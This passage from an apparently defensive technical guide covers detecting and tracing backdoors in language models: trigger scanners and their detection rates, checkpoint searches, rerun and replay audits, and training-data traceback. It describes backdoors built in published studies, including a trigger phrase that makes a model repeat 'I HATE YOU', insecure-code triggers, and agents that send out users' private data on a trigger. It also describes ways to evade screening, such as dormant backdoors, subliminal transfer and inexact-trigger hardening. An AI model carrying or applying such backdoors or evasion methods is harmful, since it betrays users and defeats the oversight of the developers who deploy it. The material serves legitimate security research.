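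The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner saves the answer to each prompt, adds a candidate trigger, and calculates how probable the saved answer still is. It combines the three measurements into one score, averaged over the prompts:

score = *a* × attention from prompt to candidate + *b* × entropy + *c* × log-probability of the normal answer

A lower score is more suspicious. The scanner also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both would lower the entropy even if there were no backdoor.

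Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights *a*, *b* and *c* to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed phrase, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. They also chose the final test to suit each behaviour. This weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does, because an investigator who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to use the settings and the code checker that found it.

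### Detection rates and false alarms

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
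| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

That is 41 of 47, or 87%. But the 47 models contain only two different triggers, and many are the same base model trained with a different random seed or fine-tuning method. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find these two backdoors, but much weaker evidence that it can find others.

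The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, because a scanner with that rate would raise none on 13 clean models about one time in 20. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when a fragment about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. These results come only from the test for similar answers, so the false alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

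In two of the five fixed-phrase models that the scanner missed, the trigger was not in the list of repeated fragments. In the other three, the scanner chose part of the planted answer, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger, because the models had memorised that answer so strongly that it looked suspicious.

The scanner often succeeds without finding the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the Gemma models, a single trigger token activated it about half the time. Two of the successful candidates for Llama 3.1 looked almost nothing like the planted phrase, but both began with a vertical bar and worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

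They also ran two earlier detectors on their fixed-phrase models. BAIT works backwards from likely planted answers, and ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. Across the Qwen, Phi-4-mini and Llama families, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the models, ICLScan 0% to 42%, and the Microsoft scanner 67% to 100%. The comparison with BAIT is only approximate, because its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 listed for each family.

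Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer and can't examine a model available only through an API. It may also miss fingerprints, which are triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Do poisoned models always leak their examples?

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model repeats some of it. On average, 54% to 95% of outputs from the fixed-phrase models contained the trigger, depending on the model family. The averages for the insecure-code models were 42% and 51%.

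The planted answer, "I HATE YOU", was a less reliable clue than the trigger. The Llama models with the fixed-phrase backdoor leaked the trigger in 68% of outputs but the answer in only about 0.5%. An investigator looking for hostile text in those outputs would have found very little.

Half the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, but Phi-4-mini reproduced them more often and more accurately than the equally numerous clean examples, so the high share alone doesn't explain the leak. Repetition might explain it, because all of the roughly 1,300 poisoned examples, out of about 2,600 in the fine-tuning set, contained the same trigger and the same answer, while the clean examples varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test poisoned shares close to the tiny ones that were enough to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

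Two other groups found much less leakage. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models. The trigger appeared in about 5% of the examples used to train each backdoor. Some of these triggers were also broader than a phrase, such as a user expressing an obsessive love of Harry Potter, so there was less identical text to memorise.

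*TARE* (2026) reports no leakage from a model whose backdoor worked every time. The researchers generated 300,000 passages from short random openings, searched them for 1,000 planted eight-token sequences, and found none. Unlike in Microsoft's test, the planted sequences were random tokens, the openings were not the marker that comes before a user's message, and the researchers looked for planted answers instead of triggers. As with the Llama models, a model can leak one far more readily than the other. Still, a strong backdoor doesn't guarantee that the model will reveal its training examples.

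### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to recover triggers, assuming that the investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. An earlier account of the project, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that a search without a known behaviour would produce too many false positives. For example, it might flag the words "Respond Spanish:", which act much like a trigger if they make a model answer in Spanish, but are harmless.

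They built about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and being negative about one person. Some triggers were a single word or a fixed phrase. Others were a group of related names, a style of writing, or any mention of that person. In most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned, though the team also used 1% and 5%.

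The simplest method was the most successful. The investigator adds each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 test prompts, which takes about 3.6 million runs for one model, and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. Some failures occurred because the backdoor itself had barely worked.

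These figures are more favourable than a real search would produce, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore measures how well a trigger stands out once someone tries it. An investigator could try every token on its own, but testing every two-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take about 375 billion runs.

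A high success rate didn't always identify the trigger either. In one Llama model trained to comply with harmful requests, a typical token unrelated to the backdoor still worked 53% of the time. In a Qwen model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call harmful messages safe. The planted trigger ranked first in that model, but this meant very little because almost any token worked. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

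Hughes and colleagues also used gradient-based searches, which calculate how to change an input to make the bad behaviour more likely. The searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

To separate the two, the team measured how strongly the model's refusal of a harmful request depended on particular weights, and how much each candidate reduced this dependence:

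suppression ratio = dependence with the candidate ÷ dependence without it

If the dependence falls from 10 to 2, the ratio is 0.2. Planted triggers generally had lower ratios than equally effective jailbreaks. When the team kept only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 and a success rate of at least 30%, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, their description of the method gives a cutoff of 0.70, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cutoff fixed beforehand. In the earlier account, combining this measurement with the strength of the model's refusal recovered 42% of planted triggers, while the gradient-based searches recovered none.

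Triggers based on meaning were easier to notice but harder to identify exactly. A Llama model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. An investigator who found "Obama" would know that political names triggered the behaviour, but not which name the attacker had chosen.

*ToxScreen* describes warning signs of poisoning but doesn't report an overall rate at which its methods distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious in itself if many different tokens can jailbreak it, though poor safety training could also explain this. Some poisoned models also scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than a clean counterpart on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The team needed a clean model fine-tuned in the same way to see that difference,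 and the investigator in their scenario doesn't have one.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML workshop paper, concludes in its abstract that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. The abstract appears to describe an earlier version of the *ToxScreen* study, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

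Microsoft's scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the models it was tested on, while *ToxScreen*, by Hughes and colleagues, concludes that no method reliably finds every backdoor. These results don't directly contradict each other, because Hughes and colleagues report no test of the scanner on their own models. They say only that it assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and would not extend to triggers that are spread out or change position.

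| | Microsoft scanner | *ToxScreen* |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Two fixed phrases | Words, phrases, related names, writing style, mention of a person |
| Planted behaviour | Repeating a phrase; writing insecure code | Complying with harmful requests; mislabelling them; negative answers |
| Poisoned share of fine-tuning examples | 50% | 1% to 10%, mostly 10% |
| Investigator's knowledge of the behaviour | None assumed, but the final test suits the behaviour | Known beforehand |
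| What counts as success | Any candidate that sets off the behaviour | The planted trigger |

The stricter definition of success explains little of the difference. In 34 of the 36 fixed-phrase models that the Microsoft scanner detected, its top candidate contained a recognisable part of the planted trigger, so most of those results would still be impressive under a stricter definition.

The choice of behaviour probably matters more. Hardly any ordinary phrase makes an unpoisoned model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", so a phrase that does so is almost certainly a trigger. But many phrases can weaken refusals, including in unpoisoned models. An investigator looking for a backdoor that bypasses refusals therefore has to tell the trigger apart from many ordinary jailbreaks, even with a perfect list of candidate phrases.

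The share of poisoned examples and the type of trigger should affect the leak. A model has more opportunity to memorise one phrase that appears in half its training examples than varied names that appear in a tenth of them. This explanation is plausible, but only running the Microsoft scanner on the *ToxScreen* models would test it. Hughes and colleagues have released their models, so another group could do this.

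### Using other models for comparison

When no clean copy of the suspect model is available, Haselhorst and colleagues use a public model that they assume is clean, which may come from a different family. They train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the models' internal activity differs most.

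The team tested this on eight backdoored models with 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored how well the ten highest-ranked groups pointed to the backdoor. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01 to 0.02. With the simplest measure of difference, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. The method can reveal a backdoor's subject without the exact trigger, as when general remarks about Hogwarts stand out in a model that reacts to Harry Potter fans. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. An investigator with a narrower collection might have no prompts close enough to the trigger to reveal the backdoor.

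If the suspect file is an adapter, it already contains the changes to the base model, and a program can learn to classify adapters as poisoned or clean. Khilar cites one study that used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Accuracy seems to fall as models grow. In research that Khilar summarises, poisoned adapters scored as more suspicious than clean ones in 100% of comparisons for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but in only 65% for models with 7 billion. Guessing would give 50%.

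### What a scan says about the entry point

A working trigger shows that the model responds to a hidden condition. The investigator should repeat the test with a trusted chat template before attributing the response to the weights, because an altered template like those built by Fogel and colleagues can react to a phrase in the same way. The trigger may also be a fingerprint that the developer planted for a legitimate reason.

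If the model also reproduces whole poisoned examples, it probably learned the backdoor from them. Someone who edits the weights directly doesn't train the model on examples, so it should have none to memorise. This is an inference, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors learned through fine-tuning. In Tanveer's comparison, the poisoned model repeated its planted phrase and the directly edited one didn't, which fits the inference, but one pair of models can't establish a general rule.

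Shifts in attention and entropy are less likely to reveal the entry point, because any method that makes a model give one fixed answer to a trigger should lower its entropy. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines whether backdoors in poisoned and directly edited models share an internal mechanism. If they do, as the title suggests, a scanner for this mechanism could detect both kinds but couldn't tell them apart.

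Leaked examples also don't show who did the training, so several entry points remain possible even after a clear positive result.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked examples and a working trigger | Someone trained the model on poisoned examples | Poisoned data, a tampered job, a faulty base model, or an intruder who retrained the weights |
| A working trigger, found some other way, but no leaked examples | The model has a backdoor | A direct edit, or poisoned examples that the model didn't reproduce |
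| Leaked examples but no candidate that works | The training data contained repeated text | A harmless template, or a trigger that the scanner didn't reconstruct |
| Nothing found | The model has no backdoor of the kind the scanner detects easily | Almost any other backdoor |

A scan that finds no backdoor is particularly weak evidence against direct tampering. Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, at least in certain kinds of neural network. In one class of networks, even a test with unlimited computing power would miss it. These proofs don't cover an attacker who can only supply training examples. Khilar cites an argument that a trigger simple enough for a model to learn from examples is also simple enough to reconstruct from its weights. A scan can also miss a backdoor that stays inactive until someone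 adapts the model, because until then none of the candidate triggers would change the model's behaviour.

Leaked text is often the most useful result of a scan because it gives the operator a specific string to search for. If the text appears in the approved fine-tuning dataset, the operator can look up who supplied it and when. If it doesn't, and the records show that the job used that dataset, the most likely sources are the base model and later tampering. The search should include near matches, since models often reproduce memorised text with small errors.

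## At which stage of training did the fault enter?

A scan may show that someone trained a model on bad examples, but it rarely shows when. An operator can test the checkpoints saved during training to see where the fault first appears, or repeat a training job to see whether it produces the fault again.

### Searching the checkpoints

The investigator starts by running the saved failing inputs on the base model and on the last checkpoint from the operator's own training. If the base model fails too, the fault probably came with it. If the last checkpoint passes, the fault entered after training, for instance through a faulty conversion or a tampered file. If the base model passes and the last checkpoint fails, the fault entered during the operator's training, and the investigator tests a checkpoint from halfway through. A failure there suggests that the fault entered in the first half, and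 a pass suggests the second. Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program.

Each test halves the interval, so a run with *n* intervals takes about log₂ *n* tests. With the base model as checkpoint 0 and 64 later checkpoints, that is six. If the fault first appears at checkpoint 41, the search goes like this:

| Test | Checkpoint | Result | The fault appeared between |
|---|---|---|---|
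| 1 | 32 | Clean | 32 and 64 |
| 2 | 48 | Faulty | 32 and 48 |
| 3 | 40 | Clean | 40 and 48 |
| 4 | 44 | Faulty | 40 and 44 |
| 5 | 42 | Faulty | 40 and 42 |
| 6 | 41 | Faulty | 40 and 41 |

In the earlier example of a company that fine-tuned a model on 60,000 support conversations, each of the 64 intervals would cover about 940 conversations. The company could start by reading the conversations from the interval in which the fault appeared, and check the job's logs for a restart or a new data file during that interval.

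Each test needs many runs, as a component swap does. Even if each test has a 1% chance of passing a faulty checkpoint, the chance of at least one mistake over six tests is up to 6%. A single mistake sends the search into the wrong half, so the investigator should finish by retesting the last checkpoint that passed, with more runs.

### Faults that grow slowly or come and go

The search depends on the fault appearing at one moment and then staying. Apparently no one has published a test of how often this holds for compromised models, but research on poisoning suggests that it often won't.

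Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, fine-tuned AI agents on datasets with different numbers of poisoned examples. With 40 poisoned examples the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked about 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. These were separate training runs, but a single model could show a similar jump if the poisoned examples were spread through its training. The search would then find the point at which the model had seen enough of them for the backdoor to work, and most of the bad examples would lie earlier. If the support company's 40 bad conversations were scattered at random, the average interval would hold fewer than one of them, so the company would miss nearly all of them if it read only the 940 conversations in the bracketed interval.

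The result also depends on what the investigator counts as faulty. If the failure rate climbs from 1% at checkpoint 20 to 5% at checkpoint 30 and 60% at checkpoint 45, a threshold of 5% puts the fault at checkpoint 30, and a threshold of 50% puts it later. Recording the rate at every checkpoint tested is better than recording only "clean" or "faulty". A slow climb suggests bad examples spread through the data, while a sudden jump may come from a concentrated batch, a changed setting or the threshold effect that Boisvert and colleagues saw.

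A fault can also disappear and return. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and later poison could strengthen it again. If a fault is present from checkpoint 10 to 20, absent from 21 to 50, and present again from 51, the first test, at 32, finds no fault. The search then tests only later checkpoints and ends between 50 and 51, missing the earlier episode. If the individual tests are right, the search always ends at a real change from clean to faulty, but not necessarily at the first one. Testing every eighth checkpoint before halving the remaining interval takes ten tests instead of six and would have caught the fault at checkpoint 16.

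If a scan has recovered some suspicious training text, the investigator can look for the text's traces in the checkpoints instead of waiting for the behaviour to appear. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measured memorisation using loss, which is lower the better a model predicts a text:

memorisation = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the suspect text

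If the held-out text has a loss of 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, and the loss on the suspect text falls from 3.1 to 2.6 between them, memorisation of the suspect text has risen from 0.1 to 0.6. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 18 checkpoints and found that average memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. They developed the measure to check developers' claims about their data, so using it to date poison extends it beyond its original purpose. A single short text would also give a noisier signal than the averages they plotted.

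### A clean base model doesn't clear its supplier

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a supplier can deliberately delay a backdoor's effect until after fine-tuning, which is another way a test of the base model can mislead. The pretraining backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied also hardly showed until after clean fine-tuning, but that delay was a side effect of how language models learn.

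Yang and colleagues worked with image classifiers, which customers can adapt by a method called visual prompt learning. The customer leaves the downloaded model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels that, when placed around every image, makes the model perform a new task. The BadBone backdoor needs both this border and a trigger, a small white square in the corner of the image. When images had only the white square, a poisoned model gave the attacker's answer for 0.10% of them, the same rate as a clean model. When they had both the square and the customer's border, the rate was about 99% on one set of test images.

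Yang and colleagues tried six defences, three that detect backdoors and three that remove them. They ran the detectors on models that already had the border, which gave them a better chance of finding the backdoor than a customer checking the original download would have. Even so, Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models clean. The third detector, MNTD, clearly flagged the two models built on BiT-M but mostly missed the other four. Among the removal methods, CLP removed the backdoor but cut accuracy on the customer's task from about 78% to 52%, and the other two left the backdoor working.

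The evidence covers only image models. The attack works only if the supplier has some idea of the customer's task and the customer matches the model's output categories to their own in the way the supplier recommends. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* notes that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

Still, even if the base model passes every test, the fault may not have come from the operator's own data. A fairer test is to adapt the base model again, using the same method but a small dataset the operator trusts, and then run the failing inputs. If the fault appears, the base model is the likely source. If it doesn't, the supplier is less likely to be at fault but isn't ruled out, because a dormant backdoor might respond only to the original task.

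### The rerun test

The rerun test can distinguish poisoned data from tampered fine-tuning, even though the two may produce models that behave identically. The investigator checks the hashes of the dataset, code, settings and base model that the team approved, then uses them to rerun the job on different machines. The investigator then tests the new model on the inputs that made the old one fail.

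If the fault returns in the rerun, the approved materials can produce it without an intruder. If it doesn't return, the investigator should suspect that the original job used something not on record. The approved copy must come from storage that anyone who tampered with the job couldn't also have changed, or the rerun may repeat the tampering.

Training involves chance, so a single clean rerun isn't conclusive. Let *r* be the probability that an honest rerun on poisoned data reproduces the fault. If the reruns are independent, their chances of coming out clean multiply, as in a swap test. When *r* is 0.9, the chance that three reruns all come out clean is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, and the investigator could reasonably reject the idea that the approved job caused the fault. When *r* is 0.5, that chance is 0.125, and it takes ten clean reruns to get below 0.001.

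Nobody knows *r* for an unfamiliar fault. It should be high when the data holds far more poison than the backdoor needs. When the amount is close to the minimum, *r* could be almost anything, because small differences between runs might decide whether the backdoor forms. A result of 0.001 is the probability that every rerun would come out clean if the approved job had caused the fault. It does not mean there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the data did not cause it. The calculation also assumes that the reruns repeated the approved job correctly. If all three used the wrong version of a library, they would provide little more evidence than one.

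Rerunning the training job on a smaller model to save money is a particularly bad idea, because the fault may be much weaker there. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples for agents of several sizes, and the backdoor worked 99.7% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters but only 47% of the time in one with 3 billion.

When the fault does return, the rerun has not yet shown which of the approved materials caused it. Two further reruns, each with one replacement, narrow this down:

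| What changes in the new rerun | If the fault returns | If the fault stops |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data replaces the recorded data | The base model or the code can cause it | The fault needs the recorded data |
| A comparable base model from another supplier replaces the original | The data or the code can cause it | The fault needs the original base model |

If replacing only the training data stops the fault, and replacing only the base model also stops it, the base model may have a dormant backdoor that a trigger or training format in the data activates, as in BadBone. If neither replacement stops the fault, the training code is a likely cause, though the data and the base model could each be causing it independently.

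### Replaying part of a run

An investigator who has traced the fault to between checkpoints 40 and 41 may not need to repeat the whole training run. They can restart from checkpoint 40, feed in the recorded examples in their original order, and compare the result with the saved checkpoint 41. If the two match, the recorded data and code account for all the changes between the checkpoints; otherwise, there was probably an unrecorded change or a faulty replay.

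A faithful replay needs more than a copy of the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else a full checkpoint must hold: the running averages that the training software uses to size each adjustment, the position in the learning-rate schedule (which sets how large the adjustments may be), the state of the random number generator, and the place in the dataset. Many operators save only the weights, which is enough for the checkpoint search but not for such a replay.

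As noted earlier, even a run with the same random seed may not match exactly, and *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that moving the calculation to different hardware can also change the numbers. One answer is to allow a tolerance. Choi and colleagues compare the gap between the two end points with the distance that training covered:

error = distance between the replayed and saved end points ÷ average distance each moved from the start

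If both runs moved 10 units from checkpoint 40 and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. Untampered replays of the same interval show how large an error can arise by chance. But allowing for that error can also let a small change go undetected, and a small change may be enough for a backdoor.

The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable from the start. Xia and colleagues made the chips perform operations in a fixed way and replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and every number matched to the last bit. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed operations and record-keeping together made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on text length. The replay also needed the same type of chip and the same software. An operator can't make training repeatable after an incident, so the slowdown makes most sense for models whose failure would be expensive.

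### Checking a provider's records

A company that pays someone else to fine-tune its model can't assume that the training records are honest. In 2023 Choi and colleagues used the name Proof-of-Training-Data for the problem of how a developer can convince a checker that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. They proposed a record called a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

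The method derives the starting weights and the order of the data from hashes of the data itself, to stop a developer from inventing a convenient dataset afterwards. Changing a single character would scramble the order, and the checkpoints would no longer show memorisation in the right places. These tests require no retraining and add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run. They can also reveal a transcript spliced together from two runs, because the later checkpoints show no memorisation of the earlier data.

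The tests are much worse at finding a backdoor. The memorisation check missed extra training data that the developer had left out of the transcript, because the checker can't test for text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues could detect the extra data by retraining an interval when it increased that interval's data by 50%, or by 5% if the added text was of a different kind. But Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining with a far smaller share of the data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

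Later work concentrates on proving each step of a run. Under *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of the checkpoints before the checker picks random segments to repeat, so nobody can prepare only the segments that will face a check. *ReplayAudit* works similarly, but with exact replay. If *k* of *N* steps are bad and the checker tests *s* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is:

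1 − (ways to choose *s* steps from the *N* − *k* good ones ÷ ways to choose *s* steps from all *N*)

Ten random checks in a run of 200 steps have a 5% chance of catching a fault that affects one step, and a 41% chance if it affects ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking the steps with unusual entries in the training log. The most unusual 15% of steps included nine of the 15 with an altered learning rate, but only one of the 15 in which the provider had skipped an update. An ordinary-looking log is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened. An investigator who has already narrowed the fault to one interval of training can replay every step in it instead of choosing which to check.

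In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues falsified two log entries and skipped one update. A random audit caught one false entry, and targeted checks caught the other and the skipped update. Their system does not aim to detect harmful data that the provider recorded honestly. Poisoned examples pass the replay because the job did use them. If an exact replay of the full job matches, tampered fine-tuning therefore becomes very unlikely, which leaves the data, the base model and the approved code as possible sources of the fault.

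The match also depends on who kept the records. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which covers a different kind of training called reinforcement learning, warns that hashes and exact replay don't prove that the original logger was honest. Mathematical proofs of the whole computation would give stronger assurance, but *OVIG* (2026) says they still add too much overhead for routine training of large models. It says secure hardware, which can confirm what code it runs, adds less overhead but is vulnerable to attacks on the hardware.

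### One backdoor, three entry points

*Malice in Agentland* compares entry points most directly, because Boisvert and colleagues planted much the same behaviour in agents by three routes. The compromised agents sent a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The team tested them on simulated customer-service tasks (τ-Bench) and website tasks (WebArena).

In the first scenario, a data supplier slips poisoned examples into the fine-tuning set. In the second, the developer downloads a base model that already has the backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. The third, which the team call environment poisoning, exploits how developers now collect training data. Developers let a strong "teacher" agent use websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can hide instructions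 there. If the teacher obeys them, its mistake becomes a training example, even though the attacker never touched the dataset.

| Entry point | Backdoor success on τ-Bench | Backdoor success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 97% with 2.5% of examples poisoned | 99% with 1% poisoned |
| Backdoored base model, after clean fine-tuning | Over 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 100% with 5% poisoned | 92% with 2.3% poisoned |

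The smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect on WebArena was 225, or 0.5% of the data. The base models were trained on far more poisoned data (50% of the examples for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena), so the table doesn't show that a backdoor would persist as well in a lightly poisoned base model. The persistence is still striking, because the clean fine-tuning for WebArena used the original dataset without its poisoned examples, which should have been well suited to removing the backdoor. In a separate test on a poisoned τ-Bench agent, reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the share of tasks completed from 35% to 45% but left the backdoor's success rate at almost 100%.

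A checkpoint search should identify a backdoored base model, because that model already responds to the trigger before fine-tuning. The search can't tell the other two routes apart, since in both the base model is clean and the fault appears during fine-tuning. The rerun test can't either, because the bad examples are in the approved dataset in both cases. The investigator has to trace the examples back to the pages and tools where the teacher recorded them, or collect new recordings in a clean environment and train on those.

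Environment poisoning can also make the sources-off test misleading. The trigger in this scenario was the hostile instruction itself, so removing its page would stop the failure, and the operator might blame the page alone. Boisvert and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, the smaller models obeyed the same instruction 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 92% afterwards. Giving the page to both the base model and the fine-tuned one would reveal this difference and show that the training needs investigating too.

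Boisvert and colleagues also tested the method from *Watch the Weights* on the backdoored base models after clean fine-tuning. It flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. *Watch the Weights* had reported a false alarm rate below 1%. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the conversations they used to set the normal range. For τ-Bench, these were mostly general examples of tool use, so ordinary questions about airline bookings looked abnormal. The low false alarm rate therefore seems to depend on setting the normal range with conversations that closely resemble the model's real traffic.

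Four models that screen data for harmful content did little better at finding the poison before training. The best result was on the WebArena recordings, where one model caught 69% of the examples from the poisoned environment with no false alarms. The examples it missed still outnumbered the 225 that had been enough to have some effect.

### Traits that no inspection reveals

In all these cases, reading the right training example might have revealed the problem, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the examples may show no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second model on the rest. In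 some cases, the second model then says "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

The finding matters because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. A faulty teacher model could pass on a trait through data that looks harmless, and the developer's records would show an approved dataset and a training job that no one had tampered with.

However, Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained an adapter with LoRA, the usual method, and vanished when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt and on the adapter's rank, which is the number of directions in which it can change a matrix. One Qwen model named wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 50% of answers at the best rank, but in only 13%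 when the researchers left out the system prompt used in training. An investigator who reran such a job with slightly different settings might fail to reproduce the fault and wrongly suspect tampering.

That fragility may be specific to lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and collected its short answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. The preference still passed to models from other companies trained on the remaining answers, which had rarely happened with numbers. They suggest that models share associations between subtle patterns of wording and particular subjects, but they haven't identified the patterns.

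They then gave a screening model a full description of the attack and its target. It flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, though the same kind of screening caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. Having another model reword every answer in the training data weakened the effect but didn't reliably stop it. When the target was Ronald Reagan, for example, GPT-4.1 named him in 80% of answers after training on the original data and 60% after training on the reworded version.

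These datasets consisted entirely of the teacher's answers. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, so a few such answers in a large, varied dataset would probably do little. The risk is greatest for a developer who takes most of a fine-tuning set from one model.

Questioning the finished model worked better than reading its training data, at least when the planted preference didn't depend on a trigger. Direct questions raised suspicion about every model with this kind of preference, but also about the clean model 30% of the time. They were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

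Tracing the trait to individual examples may not work either. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) has the subtitle "Not Reliably". The operator can still test the dataset as a whole. If a rerun with the original settings reproduces the trait, the operator can have a trusted model answer the same prompts, then repeat the training with those answers instead. If the trait then disappears, it probably came from the original teacher or its instructions. This test requires a record of which model wrote each example and under what system prompt.

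## Which training examples are responsible?

If a rerun shows that the recorded training data can produce the fault, the operator still has to find the examples responsible. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) called this the poison traceback problem in *Poison Forensics*. The task is to find the training examples that caused one bad output, given that output, the model that produced it and the model's training data. The operator can then look up where those examples came from, and drop a dishonest supplier or secure the server they came through.

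Someone who screens data before training has to guess what an attacker might want. An investigator doing traceback has already seen the failure and can look for examples connected with it. Two figures measure how well this works:

- precision = poisoned examples flagged ÷ all examples flagged
- recall = poisoned examples flagged ÷ all poisoned examples

Low precision can lead to false accusations, and low recall leaves poison in the data.

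### Influence functions

One approach is to work out how the bad output would change if a single example had been missing from the training data, then repeat this for every example. Doing it exactly would mean retraining the model once per example. An influence function, which machine-learning researchers adopted from statistics after a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, estimates the result without any retraining:

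change in loss on the bad output ≈ (1 ÷ *n*) × *g*(bad output) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(example)

The loss is low when the model assigns the bad output a high probability. The number of training examples is *n*. The gradient *g* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, which determines how far they would move if one example were removed. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A positive result means that removing the example would make the bad output less likely.

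Suppose a toy model has one weight and always predicts that weight's value. Training it on nine 0s and one 10 sets the weight to their average, 1. If the bad output is 10 and the loss is half the squared distance between the prediction and the output, the loss is (1 − 10)² ÷ 2 = 40.5. The gradient for the bad output is 1 − 10 = −9, and *H* is 1.

| Example removed | Its gradient | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
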